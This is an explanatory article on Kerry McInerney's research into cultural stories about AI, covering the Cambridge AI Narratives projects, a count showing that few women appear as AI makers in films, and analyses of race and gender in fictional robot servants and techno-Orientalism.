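# Kerry McInerney on the stories told about AI: gender, race and who counts as human

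## What is the Centre's research on AI stories, and where does McInerney fit in?

Kerry McInerney, who earlier published as Kerry Mackereth, researches the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She works on gender and racial discrimination, and part of that work concerns the stories people tell about AI in films, news and politics. She did much of it at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Centre began studying such stories in 2017, before she joined, on the view that how people picture intelligent machines affects how engineers build them, who adopts them and how governments regulate them.

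### Narratives and imaginaries

The Centre set out its approach in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report takes its definition of a narrative from the literary theorist Mieke Bal, who includes any set of "texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts" that tells a story. The term "AI narrative" therefore covers the Terminator films, a newspaper article about machine learning, and an advert in which a mother sets up Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The word "AI" need not appear, since robots, androids and automata qualify if somebody credits them with intelligence. By this definition, the oldest known example is in Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has servants made of gold who can think and speak.

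An imaginary is more settled than a story. It is a shared picture of what a technology is, whom it serves and what future it will bring. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) takes the term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and society, who define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, a group must share the vision, institutions such as ministries or companies must build it into their plans, and people must act it out in public, as a government does when it launches a national AI strategy. The term can also cover futures that people fear. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the Centre's leading researchers on the subject, have argued that any account of imaginaries should explicitly include the role of stories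 in making them.

### The AI Narratives project, 2017–2018

The Centre and the Royal Society started the AI Narratives project in 2017, after a public dialogue on machine learning raised questions for the Society about how people talk about the technology. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) described the problem as a mismatch between the humanlike machines in most stories and real AI, which sat inside larger systems and helped doctors detect breast cancer or sped up the emergency response to a flood. Four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018 brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. They discussed which stories dominate, what happened with earlier technologies, how stories shape AI research, and what science communicators and artists might do differently. The Centre lists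 seven authors for the resulting report, headed by Claire Craig of the Royal Society and including Cave and Dihal.

Craig and her co-authors studied only the English-speaking West, mainly Britain. They found a strong preference there for machines with human bodies, partly because film and television need bodies to show. A machine with a body usually also has a sex, often an exaggerated one, as with the muscular T-800 of the Terminator films or the beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina* (2014). Plots tend toward extremes, and more readily toward disaster than bliss, because a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. The range narrows further because studios fund films that resemble past successes, and newspapers short of time reuse familiar images, which in Britain very often means the Terminator.

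The report contains two separate complaints about these stories. One is that they are inaccurate and draw attention away from the AI that exists. The other is that some groups seldom write the influential stories, seldom appear in them as protagonists, or appear as stereotypes, which workshop participants called "narrative injustice". In *Ex Machina*, a man chosen mainly because he will find Ava attractive decides whether she has humanlike intelligence. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. Even the fear that a more intelligent machine will rule us may echo colonial history, in which one group claimed that its superior intelligence entitled it to dominate another.

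The complaint about accuracy has aged less well. In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, Craig and her co-authors thought humanlike AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all, and they judged stories against that forecast. Some plots that were beyond the technology then may no longer be. Whether the stories are fair to women or to people of colour does not depend on any such forecast, and McInerney's work mostly continues this side of the project.

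The report recommends that scientists be open about uncertainty, that a wider range of people write the stories and appear in them, and that institutions give the public more chances to discuss AI with researchers. It rejects any attempt to control public stories as neither achievable nor desirable.

### How stories might change AI, and how good the evidence is

Craig and her co-authors describe several ways that stories affect technology. Most people know little about how AI works, so they judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. Stories of miraculous AI raise hopes that products cannot meet and lead developers to over-promise, and the resulting disappointment damages trust in the whole field. Frightening stories can draw attention away from present problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, or put people off tools that would help them.

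Policy can go wrong in a similar way when politicians respond to the stories that move their voters, or believe the stories themselves. They may then neglect a sector that needs rules, or spend years regulating a danger that never arrives. Research funding may also go to whatever is prominent, at the expense of other fields.

The influence of stories on career choices matters most for McInerney's work. If stories present AI as work for a certain kind of man, other people may not enter the field, and those who do enter it go on to shape later stories. The film study she later co-wrote depends on this loop.

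There is good evidence of patterns in the stories, but much weaker evidence of the stories' effects. The report relies heavily on historical examples. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the United States' atomic energy agency, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people still cited the phrase as an example of hype. Genetically modified crops became a focus for worries about corporate control and the legacy of colonialism, which drew the debate away from the risks and benefits of the plants themselves.

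These cases are suggestive, but they are the recollections of people who took part in the debates, and we can't know how nuclear policy would have developed without Strauss's phrase. Hiroshima and Chernobyl were also real events, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of the stories told about them. The nuclear case also complicates the idea that frightening stories do harm, because some participants thought fear had helped by pushing the people who ran the technology to take safety seriously.

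Other evidence is more directly about AI but doesn't show that stories cause people's beliefs about it. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, analysed a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same worry in the Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning. They may have learned it from films, or the films and the public may both draw on an older worry. *Scary Robots*, a survey by the Centre, examined what the UK public believe AI is and how far they subscribe to utopian and dystopian narratives about it. Such a survey can show that people hold these beliefs, but not that they got them from stories.

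Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described the hopeful stories as over-optimistic or as treating AI like magic, and the fearful ones as tales of superintelligent takeover or of threats to a person's job and safety. All of them thought this polarisation was unhelpful. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what experts believe about stories and did not study the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that dominant narratives exist, so the interviewees' agreement on that point is weak evidence for it.

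On careers, the 2018 report cites qualitative research suggesting that science fiction significantly influences AI researchers, and calls for a large survey to establish this. It also calls for studies of media coverage and detailed case studies of particular researchers. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives* credits the project with alerting policymakers to the power of stories and with collaborations with Boeing and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. But this is the university's own account, and policymakers listening to the researchers would not show that films affect policy.

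### Global AI Narratives

The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) compares the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat from Japanese fiction. Japanese stories also give intelligent machines bodies, but they tend to cast them as friends or tools. If the stock figure can differ that much between two rich industrial countries, the killer robot looks like a local convention, and the Centre set up Global AI Narratives to find out how widely it is shared.

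Dihal directed the project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* lists a grant of $229,960 for December 2018 to July 2021. The Centre's project page also gives 2018 to 2021, but the Centre's announcement of the final book extends the project to 2022 and names two more funders, the Leverhulme Trust and DeepMind Ethics & Society, part of the AI company DeepMind.

The organisers planned ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America. Science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists would meet at each one, and the organisers would write up the results for policymakers and the media. In slides from 2018, published by the ITU (the United Nations' telecommunications agency), Dihal listed Japan and Singapore as the first stops, followed by Africa, South America, South Asia and China. Americans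 and Europeans dominated the debate, and the organisers wanted to correct this by giving other traditions a platform and letting them learn from one another.

Craig and her co-authors had written of stories influencing AI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation makes a stronger claim, that public perceptions "will largely determine" how each region develops, uses and regulates AI. Nothing in the project's design tests this claim. Workshops that collect and compare stories can show that the Anglophone ones are not universal, which is worth knowing, but they cannot measure what effect any of the stories has.

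The main product was *Imagining AI*, which Cave and Dihal edited and Oxford University Press published in 2023. Its 25 chapters are organised by region and cover material from ancient philosophy to recent policy papers. The European chapters, as listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, include one on the Italian cyberpunk comic *Ranxerox*, one on the Polish writer Stanisław Lem and one on evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction. The Centre has continued this work with *Many Worlds of AI*, the first of a series of biennial conferences with the University of Bonn. Talks at the conference ranged from Buddhist approaches to technology ethics to the colonial history of technology in India.

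### McInerney's posts and projects

McInerney came to the subject through gender studies. She took her master's degree and doctorate at the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, then held a postdoctoral post there in gender and technology. The gender studies centre ran a gender and technology project with the Leverhulme Centre from October 2020 to October 2022, starting nearly two years after the Templeton grant for Global AI Narratives. St John's College, Cambridge, where she was a research associate, says she worked for both centres in those years and asked how AI unsettles our concept of the human.

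She later became a research fellow and then a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Her profile there lists three projects. Gender and AI develops feminist and queer approaches to AI. Desirable Digitalisation studies how to design AI for just and sustainable futures. Global Politics of AI, which she led with Haydn Belfield, covers AI in international relations. Her planned book on "Yellow Techno-Peril" is also about international relations. She uses the term for the return of an old anti-Asian fear in talk of an AI arms race. The profile does not list Global AI Narratives, though she has written with both Cave and Dihal.

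The profile still lists her as a senior research fellow, a post she has since left. She now lectures at the University of Auckland's School of Computer Science, and her remaining tie to the Centre is an associate fellowship, according to the Responsible Investment Association Australasia's *Dr Kerry McInerney*. In an interview with the university, *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney*, she describes much of her research as puncturing both positive and negative hype about AI, which is similar to the 2018 report's complaint about extremes. She told Corpus Christi College, where she was an undergraduate, that the danger of AI taking over the world probably gets too much attention compared with AI's environmental harms. Whether she is right depends partly on how likely a takeover is, which the study of stories cannot determine.

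### What "feminist" means in this work

Feminist analysis, as McInerney and her co-editors practise it, studies how power works through institutions, technologies and habits of thought, even when nobody involved is prejudiced. For example, a picture editor in a hurry may choose a white robot because most of the robots in the stock library are white. The editor means nothing by it, but readers still see intelligence shown in a white body in one article after another. The drawback of this approach is that a claim about structures is harder to check than a claim about somebody's motives. Whether people admit or deny prejudice doesn't settle it, so the analyst has to establish the pattern by counting or close reading.

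*Feminist AI* (2023), which McInerney edited with Jude Browne, Stephen Cave and Eleanor Drage, came out of the Gender and Technology Project. According to the Centre, its 21 chapters range from the history of the programming language Logo to a critique of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. McInerney wrote the policing chapter. In a review of the book, Ericka Johnson (2025) says the chapters share an attention to "embedded structures of power". In one chapter she discusses, Judy Wajcman and Erin Young question whether computer scientists can remove bias with an "objective" measure of fairness, since somebody has to choose the measure. Another reviewer, Kimberlyn Harrison, quotes the contributor Os Keyes, who writes that feminist theory "is and always has been about more than gender alone", and the book also discusses race, class, disability and age.

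*The Good Robot* (2024) is for a wider audience. McInerney and Drage edited the book, which grew out of the podcast of the same name. McInerney co-hosted the podcast from 2021 to 2025, according to her speaking agency, Celebrity Speakers. The book's central questions are what good technology is and whether it is possible, according to Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024). The editors say on the Good Robot website that some contributors want to make AI more inclusive, while others would rather people stepped back from new technologies and left social media altogether.

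## Who makes AI in films, and does it matter?

McInerney's main study of film, *Who makes AI?* (2023), counts the characters who make AI in influential films from 1920 to 2020. She wrote it with Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Eleanor Drage for the journal *Public Understanding of Science*. Of the 116 characters, nine (8%) were female. The four researchers took it as already established that media portrayals of a profession affect people's careers, and tested only whether women are scarce in portrayals of AI makers.

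They also wrote a companion chapter for *Feminist AI*, "Shuri in the Sea of Dudes", on how films have shaped the image of the AI engineer. Shuri, a young inventor in Marvel's superhero films, is one of the nine.

### How they counted

Cave, Dihal and colleagues explain in a public report, also titled *Who Makes AI?*, that they began with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them. Of these, 86 clearly showed or mentioned somebody who makes AI, with 116 AI makers in total.

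Choosing films by revenue and prizes makes sense, since a film's stereotypes can put people off a career only if they see it. But it leaves out television, where many viewers see fictional scientists every week. The count also isn't weighted by screen time, so Tony Stark, the hero of the *Iron Man* films, counts the same as a scientist with a few lines.

Some of the makers are companies or non-human characters. Companies are classed by the gender of whoever runs them. The 107 male makers are 88 men, 10 male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and 9 companies with male leaders. The nine female makers are seven women, an alien and an emoji. In ten films, a company makes the AI with no individual scientist in charge. This fits the nine male-led companies plus the one in *The Emoji Movie*, whose boss is a feminine emoji with a woman's voice.

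It is odd to count a company as male because its boss is a man, but doing so barely changes the result. Women are 7 of the 95 human makers, or 7.4%, compared with 7.8% in the full count.

The researchers also recorded the gender of the 142 films' directors, based on how each director presented when the film came out. By that rule, no film had a woman as its sole director, and two had a woman directing alongside a man. These were *Captain Marvel* (2019), by Anna Boden and Ryan Fleck, and *Jupiter Ascending* (2015), by the Wachowski siblings, of whom only Lana then presented as a woman.

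The rule does matter here because both Wachowskis, who also made the first three *Matrix* films, are transgender women. Counting them as women throughout gives four films directed only by women, which is still under 3% of the total.

Cave and colleagues suggest that the lack of female directors helps explain the lack of female AI makers on screen, because earlier research found fewer female protagonists in films by men. Their own sample includes too few films by women to test this. Neither *Captain Marvel* nor *Jupiter Ascending* features any of the nine female AI makers.

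### Geniuses, companies and "womb envy"

Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses and 14 as child prodigies. (The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI* gives 37 geniuses and 14% prodigies, but 37 is probably the number of male geniuses, and 14 the number of prodigies rather than a percentage.) Their main example is Stark, who builds a circuit board at four and an engine at six, and graduates from MIT at 17. As an adult he synthesises a new element and works out time travel in one night. Nobody is an expert in that many fields, and almost nobody does such work alone.

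Thirty-seven of the 38 geniuses are male. Cave and colleagues connect this to brilliance bias, the tendency to associate exceptional intellectual ability with men more than with women.

The fact that only one of the 38 geniuses is female adds little to the main result. Since 92% of all the makers are male, about 35 of the geniuses would be male even if films portrayed makers as geniuses without regard to gender. With only nine female makers, the difference between one female genius and the expected three could easily be chance. But films do portray a third of AI's creators as geniuses, and this could put women off whatever the gender of the geniuses, if the experiments on brilliance apply to films.

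In *Ex Machina* (2014), the genius who makes AI also has corporate power. Nathan Bateman runs a search engine company, and his fortune pays for a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. He works there in private, trains his AIs on data his company collected illegally, and builds female robots that he uses for sex. Cave and colleagues argue that his money and talent put him beyond the rules that bind other people.

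Companies make the AI in 32 of the 86 films, and military organisations in 10. Cave and colleagues treat both as masculine settings, since people associate business leaders and soldiers with stereotypically male traits such as dominance. These settings are a weaker sign of bias than the headcount, because companies and armed forces do develop AI, so a film set in a technology company may just be realistic.

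The most speculative of the tropes is "womb envy", the idea that men build artificial life because they can't give birth. Cave and colleagues cite the mathematician James Lighthill, who surveyed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. They found 19 cases in which a man fulfils a desire by making humanlike AI. Nine men replace a lost loved one, five make an ideal lover and six make a copy of themselves. That adds up to 20, so either one case belongs in two groups or there is a counting error. The report describes the 19 once as films and once as male engineers, but the share is 22% of either the 86 films or the 88 human men.

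McInerney told the University of Cambridge that cinema has long used AI stories "to perpetuate male fantasies", and the five ideal lovers support her claim directly. Envy of childbirth is harder to find in the nine men who replace somebody they have lost. Grief explains their actions well enough, but a count of plots can't show which explanation is right.

### The nine female makers

*Transcendence* (2014) is the researchers' main example of how films treat the women who do appear. Will and Evelyn Caster are married scientists who both have doctorates. At a public lecture, a fan asks "Dr Caster" to sign a magazine, meaning Will, while Evelyn stands beside him. She goes on stage only to introduce him. Yet for the plot to work, she has to be an AI expert, because she takes apart the system he built and adapts it to hold his uploaded mind. At the end she sacrifices herself to shut him down.

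The researchers' accounts differ on how many of the nine have lower status than a man. The summary of their public report gives four out of eight scientists, a figure the university repeated, but the body of the report names five women. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023), in the post *Who Makes AI?* on the journal's blog, list the same five and say that the other four do not have lower status than a man. So five of nine is the better figure.

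The report and the blog post also differ on how many of the characters sacrifice themselves or die for the plot. The count is three in the report and four in the blog post, which adds Evelyn Caster. Four must be right, because the report itself describes her sacrifice.

| Maker | Film | Lower status than a man | Sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frau Farbissina | *Austin Powers* (1997) | Yes, employee | No |
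| Brenda Bradford | *Inspector Gadget* (1999) | Yes, daughter | No |
| Susan Calvin | *I, Robot* (2004) | Yes, employee | No |
| Ava | *The Machine* (2013) | Yes, employee | Yes |
| Evelyn Caster | *Transcendence* (2014) | Yes, wife | Yes |
| Dr Dahlin | *Ghost in the Shell* (2017) | No | Yes |
| Smiler (an emoji) | *The Emoji Movie* (2017) | No | Yes |
| Quintessa (an alien) | *Transformers: The Last Knight* (2017) | No | No |
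| Shuri | *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018) | No | No |

Only Quintessa and Shuri escape both fates. But neither the report nor the blog post gives comparable figures for the men, so it is hard to say that films treat female makers worse. Most scientists have a boss, both in films and in real life, and male makers die too. Nathan's robots kill him in *Ex Machina*. In *Transcendence*, Will Caster is already dying when his wife uploads his mind, and his body dies soon afterwards. The scenes from *Transcendence* are better evidence than the totals, because there the film treats a man and a woman with similar qualifications differently.

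### Films and the real workforce

Cave and colleagues compare their 8% with the 22% of AI professionals worldwide who were women in 2020. At that rate, about 25 of the 116 makers would be women. If the makers were drawn at random from such a workforce, the chance of getting nine or fewer women would be less than one in a thousand. So films seem to show a more male field than the real one.

I would be more confident of this if the comparison didn't set a century of films against a single recent year.

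The earliest female maker dates from 1997, so every older film lowers the overall female share, and six of the nine female makers date from 2013 or later. Recent films may therefore come closer to the real share. But the female share since 1997 would reach 22% only if 75 of the 116 makers came from before that year, and the public report doesn't break the makers down by date.

The 22% may also be the wrong comparison, because it covers AI professionals of all kinds, while films usually show the person who invents the machine. The World Economic Forum (2018) found that women with AI skills more often used and applied AI, and men more often developed it. Cave and colleagues also cite a finding that women make up 12% of authors at leading AI conferences. At that rate, the expected number of female makers would be about 14, and nine or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Films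 may therefore only slightly exaggerate men's share of leading AI researchers.

Newer figures for the whole workforce are mostly higher. In August 2026 LinkedIn published an analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, according to Bloomberg's *AI's lucrative jobs boom is leaving women behind globally* (2026). At those rates, between 31 and 36 of the 116 makers would be female, although the sample of films ends in 2020. Women with AI backgrounds held only 13% of executive posts in the industry. UN Women, the United Nations' agency for gender equality, said women made up 30% of AI professionals but only 16% of those in research roles, as The Hitavada's *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (2026) reported.

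These numbers depend heavily on who counts as an AI professional. Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024), a study of nearly 1.6 million people, also put women's share at 22%. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) found that women's share of the LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. The share is nearly 38% if LinkedIn also counts skills it infers from people's profiles. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which tracks AI authors and inventors outside China, found almost no change in their gender balance in most countries since 2010. In the United States, women made up about 28% of this group in 2025.

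### From the screen to a career

Cave and colleagues argue that male-dominated films discourage women from entering AI, and that a field with few women may build products that work badly for women or discriminate against them. Dihal warned that the stereotypes could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The count did not study viewers, so it cannot show these effects, and the argument relies on other people's research.

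The best of that research is on brilliance. Cave and colleagues cite experiments by Lin Bian and colleagues (2018), who found that messages stressing brilliance lower women's interest in a subject or job. Experiments can show cause and effect, which surveys of women already in a career can't. But a superhero film is different from a message about what a job requires. Viewers know Tony Stark is a fantasy and may not take him as a guide to what an AI company wants from applicants.

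The "Scully effect" is more direct but much weaker as evidence. It is named after Dana Scully, the scientist in the television series *The X-Files*. In a 2018 survey, 63% of women working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) said she had been their role model. In their blog post, Cave and colleagues report this as the stronger claim that 63% called her a reason they went into science.

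Even the weaker version has problems. The survey relied on the women's memories, and girls who already liked science may have been more likely to watch the series. A survey of women who stayed in STEM also leaves out viewers who admired Scully but ended up in other fields. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series, co-published the survey and had an interest in the result.

Cave and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,000 women by the group Women in Tech, in which 18% named "perceptions" as the main reason women are put off technology work. Most respondents did not name perceptions, and these can come from parents, teachers or colleagues as well as from films.

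They also quote the communication researcher Jocelyn Steinke for the claim that media images have created and perpetuated a stereotype of women as less present and less talented in STEM. But in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals* (2017), Steinke also writes that "little is known" about how these stereotypes influence whether girls come to see themselves as future scientists. Her review supports parts of the argument. Adolescents who draw or describe a scientist mostly produce a man, they often name popular media as the source of their ideas, and some studies found that fictional scientists influence how they see the profession. The effect on their choice of career is less certain, and Steinke stresses that viewers interpret the same character differently.

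Steinke's review also suggests that the shortage of women in AI films is common to films with STEM characters. One study she cites found 7.6 men for every woman among STEM characters in films from 11 countries released between 2010 and 2013, so about 12% were women. If films do put girls off, AI films are probably only part of the cause, along with other films that portray scientists.

The audience's age matters too. Research cited by Steinke found that girls begin to lose interest in STEM at around 12, and British cinemas could not admit anyone under 15 to *Ex Machina*. *Iron Man* and *The Emoji Movie* reach children of the relevant age, so a count weighted by young audiences would be a better guide to the effect on careers than one that treats all 86 films alike. Researchers could test the effect more directly by showing some teenagers films with female AI makers and others the usual kind,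 then comparing their interest in the field. But this would measure only the effect of a film or two, and Cave and colleagues are worried about what people absorb over years of watching.

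## What do stories about humanlike machines assume about people?

Anyone who invents a nearly human machine has to give it a face, a voice, an accent and a job. Those choices depend on what the inventor thinks an ordinary person is like, so a critic can read them as evidence of who the inventor considers fully human. McInerney and her colleagues have read many films and series this way. Such readings are more open to dispute than a count of the men who make AI on screen, because a critic has to interpret what a white face or a soft voice means.

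### Machines that serve

In her main work on robot servants, a 2019 article in *Feminist Review*, McInerney argues that earlier feminist writers overlooked race when they asked whether care robots reinforce or weaken the idea that care is women's work. Women of colour have long cooked, cleaned and looked after children in white households, and in her view fictional machine carers continue that arrangement.

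McInerney compares three works. In the British television series *Humans* (2015), families buy androids to do their housework. In Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), Mexican workers stay in Mexico and remotely operate robots in the United States. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with an operating system that has a voice but no body. McInerney argues that the voice in *Her* is implicitly white, while the carers in the other two works have bodies that mark them as non-white.

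McInerney draws on Saidiya Hartman and Fred Moten, who write about slavery and its legacy, to explain the position of these carers. An enslaved person was both a worker and property. So is an android in *Humans*, because the family buys her rather than hiring her. The purchase supports what McInerney treats as a white model of the family. The household depends on someone else's cooking, cleaning and childcare, and the carer has no claim to a family of her own.

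*Sleep Dealer* fits this argument best because it explicitly shows a Mexican worker operating each machine. Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, call it a rare example of a film that shows the labour behind the technology. Americans in the story see the robots and enjoy what they produce, but never see the people who operate them.

The series *Humans* is harder to fit to McInerney's argument because it doesn't reserve service for machines of colour. *More than Skin Deep* (Park, 2021) lists an Asian nanny and a Black gardener among the show's androids, but also white home health aides and a white prostitute. McInerney could reply that the white androids also represent work that women of colour have usually done, but then an android's colour would no longer be evidence for her argument.

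Stories outside the West also link service with femininity. Wang (2025), in *Automated Care in a Domestic Space*, finds that Chinese stories about automated housework tend to pair a male consumer with a female robot. In earlier stories a bachelor has a robot wife, and in more recent ones a wealthy urban family has a robot that looks after the children. A history of white households and servants of colour can't easily explain this pattern, so the arguments about gender and race need separate support.

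Three works chosen by a critic for their relevance can't show how common a pattern is. DeFalco's *Reading Robots* has the same limitation, since it relies on two films and a novel. She concedes that her examples are not exhaustive, but argues that their images and plots recur in other robot fiction and that designers often reproduce them in real care robots. This is a good reason to study a few works closely, provided that somebody checks how often the images recur.

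Another objection is that *Humans* is meant to make viewers side with the androids. Park reads both *Humans* and *Westworld*, a series about a theme park full of androids, as explicit criticism of exploitation. In both, the machines recover memories of abuse and rebel. In *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, DeFalco finds a similar criticism in *Real Humans*, the Swedish series on which *Humans* draws, and uses it to question whether good care has to come from a human.

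McInerney accepts much of this. Her article also argues that the machine carers unsettle the divisions between subject and object and between human and machine, so she isn't accusing the writers of approving of servitude. But *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* explores the limits of sympathy for a machine that becomes conscious, by contrasting such stories with ones in which robots refuse to work. In the first series of *Humans*, viewers feel for the handful of androids that are conscious, while the ordinary models go on cleaning houses. The plot presents enslaving somebody with a hidden inner life as wrong, but it doesn't challenge the wish for a perfect servant.

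McInerney returns to machine servants in *Reprogram*, a book she wrote with Drage, which was on sale by August 2026. In its description of the book, the publisher lists "subservient, feminized assistants like Siri and Alexa" among the ways the AI industry fails women. The publisher presents the book as mainly about alternatives, such as the work of computer scientists who program "beyond the gender binary" and of union members who resist large technology companies.

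Park explains that the assistants companies sell come across as feminine because their voices are soft, soothing and patient. By default they speak standard American English. In her view, the whiteness of the voice suggests that the assistant is trustworthy, and its femininity suggests that it is attentive and willing to serve. Stock pictures, by contrast, portray AI as a man thinking alone. Of 18 robots at the top of one image search, Park counts 14 with masculine features such as square jaws and broad shoulders, and none of them smiles.

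### Machines that look white

Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that the English-speaking West mostly pictures intelligent machines as white in colour, ethnicity or both. The argument is theirs rather than McInerney's, though she and Drage commented on Cave and Dihal's 2021 paper. Cave and Dihal draw on the film scholar Richard Dyer's idea that white people seldom notice their own race and think that "other people are raced, we are just people". A designer who thinks this way and wants a machine to look simply human will make it look white.

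Cave and Dihal begin by showing that people see race in machines. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of white and Black people, then asked participants what race it was. Across the experiments, 53% to 70% named the race that matched the colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". In a video game where participants had to shoot only armed targets, they showed a bias against Black robots similar to that against Black people.

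The evidence that most machines are white is looser. Cave and Dihal survey humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images and films. They point to the white casings of robots such as Nao and Pepper, and to the white actors who play the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. The only Hispanic robot they find in Hollywood is Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, and a white actor voices him. They also repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about a former Apple employee who worked on Siri's English dialects. When he asked about African American English, his boss said that Apple's products were for "the premium market".

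Unlike the study of AI makers, this survey has no fixed sample of films. Its image evidence comes from two Google searches on one day in April 2020, and only four pictures in the first search had anything to do with race (two of white human hands and two of white robots). One paper that Cave and Dihal quote says that most humanlike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, a broader group than white, but adds that their design tends to be Eurocentric. One older exception is Rastus Robot, "the mechanical negro", a machine from 1931 shown in Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*. None of this refutes the claim that most humanlike machines are white, but the evidence doesn't show how large the majority is.

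Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The simplest is that white designers treat white as the default. They think this is not enough, because white authors have often made other intelligent beings non-white. For example, the creators of *Flash Gordon* drew its villain, the alien emperor Ming, as an East Asian stereotype.

Cave and Dihal also argue that people imagine AI as white because they expect it to be clever, professional or powerful. They trace the link between these qualities and whiteness to the colonial claim to superior intelligence, and to universities and professions that long kept people of colour out. Even when white audiences imagine machines overthrowing them, they picture conquerors who look like superior versions of themselves.

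The last explanation is the most speculative. Household robots are meant to provide a life of ease, which wealthy families have often had because women of colour worked for them. Cave and Dihal suggest that a white robot lets white people imagine having this work done without the women of colour who did it.

Together these explanations can account for almost any machine, so no single film can be strong evidence for them. A powerful white robot fits the link between whiteness and power, and a white servant fits the wish to do without servants of colour. A Black or Asian servant fits the older stereotype, as in McInerney's reading of *Humans*.

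Park objected that white machines are not all clever or powerful. Some are children, like the robot boy in *A.I.*, and some are failing with age, like Odi in *Humans*. Cave and Dihal answered that this variety supports their case, because white characters can be heroes, thugs or fools without representing their race, while storytellers confine machines of colour to a few stereotyped roles. A count of film robots by race and role could test this claim. Cave and Dihal mention an exception, the clever and morally complex android soldier whom the Black actor Anthony Mackie plays in *Outside the Wire* (2021).

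Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. That is a fair description of the technology, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people portray it, including in stock photographs of robots that have faces regardless of the software they are supposed to run.

They are more tentative about the harm such pictures do. They suggest that white machines may reinforce the association between whiteness and intelligence, and speculate that people may defer more readily to a machine they see as white when it makes decisions about people of colour. They say the explanations and the harms need further investigation.

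Changing the machines' colour would not be a simple remedy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that most robots are servants, so a designer who makes them Black or brown risks repeating racist ideas about who should serve. He would rather designers avoided giving robots a race, or even a human form. But Cave and Dihal cite a study in which people, especially Black participants, felt closer to a chatbot of their own race. Cave and Dihal see more promise in stories that criticise the stereotypes or give powerful roles to machines of colour.

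### People portrayed as machines

In techno-Orientalism, storytellers make the opposite comparison and liken people to machines. The term builds on Edward Said's 1978 argument that Western scholars confirmed their view of the West as modern by portraying the East as backward, feminine and barbaric. By the 1980s "backward" fit Japan poorly, as its car and electronics companies were alarming American competitors. In 1995 the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins used "techno-Orientalism" for a newer stereotype of Japan as technologically ahead of the West but still alien to it.

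In *Hot Take*, an episode about East Asia on her podcast The Good Robot, McInerney defines techno-Orientalism as presenting parts of the East as technologically advanced but "morally and culturally deficient". Like Said, she thinks this picture reveals more about the West's worries than about Asia. It also keeps an older mixture of fear and desire, which she sees in Western obsessions with the geisha and in the Yellow Peril, the fear of an Asian takeover.

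Her main example is cyberpunk, a genre of science fiction from the 1980s in which rebels struggle against powerful corporations. Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) is set in a bleak future Los Angeles full of East Asian signs and street life, where it is hard to tell humans from artificial people. McInerney thinks such a future looks Asian because Americans and Britons have long described Asian people as machine-like.

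She contrasts this with the treatment of Black people, whom science fiction often leaves out of the future altogether. Asian culture appears, but often as scenery. She cites the artist Astria Suparak's project on the subject, *Asian Futures, Without Asians*.

*Blade Runner* is awkward evidence for the robotic stereotype, though. Its artificial people are white, and the Asian people in its streets are human. Dyer, whom Cave and Dihal quote, thinks the Asian crowd is there to make the main characters look whiter. Both readings could be right, since a film can use an Asian setting to suggest a loss of humanity and still give the leading roles to white actors. But McInerney's reading depends on associating the setting with the plot, and a viewer could reasonably see only a crowded, cosmopolitan city. She also links cyberpunk to an American identity crisis after the Cold War, which cannot explain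 a film released in 1982.

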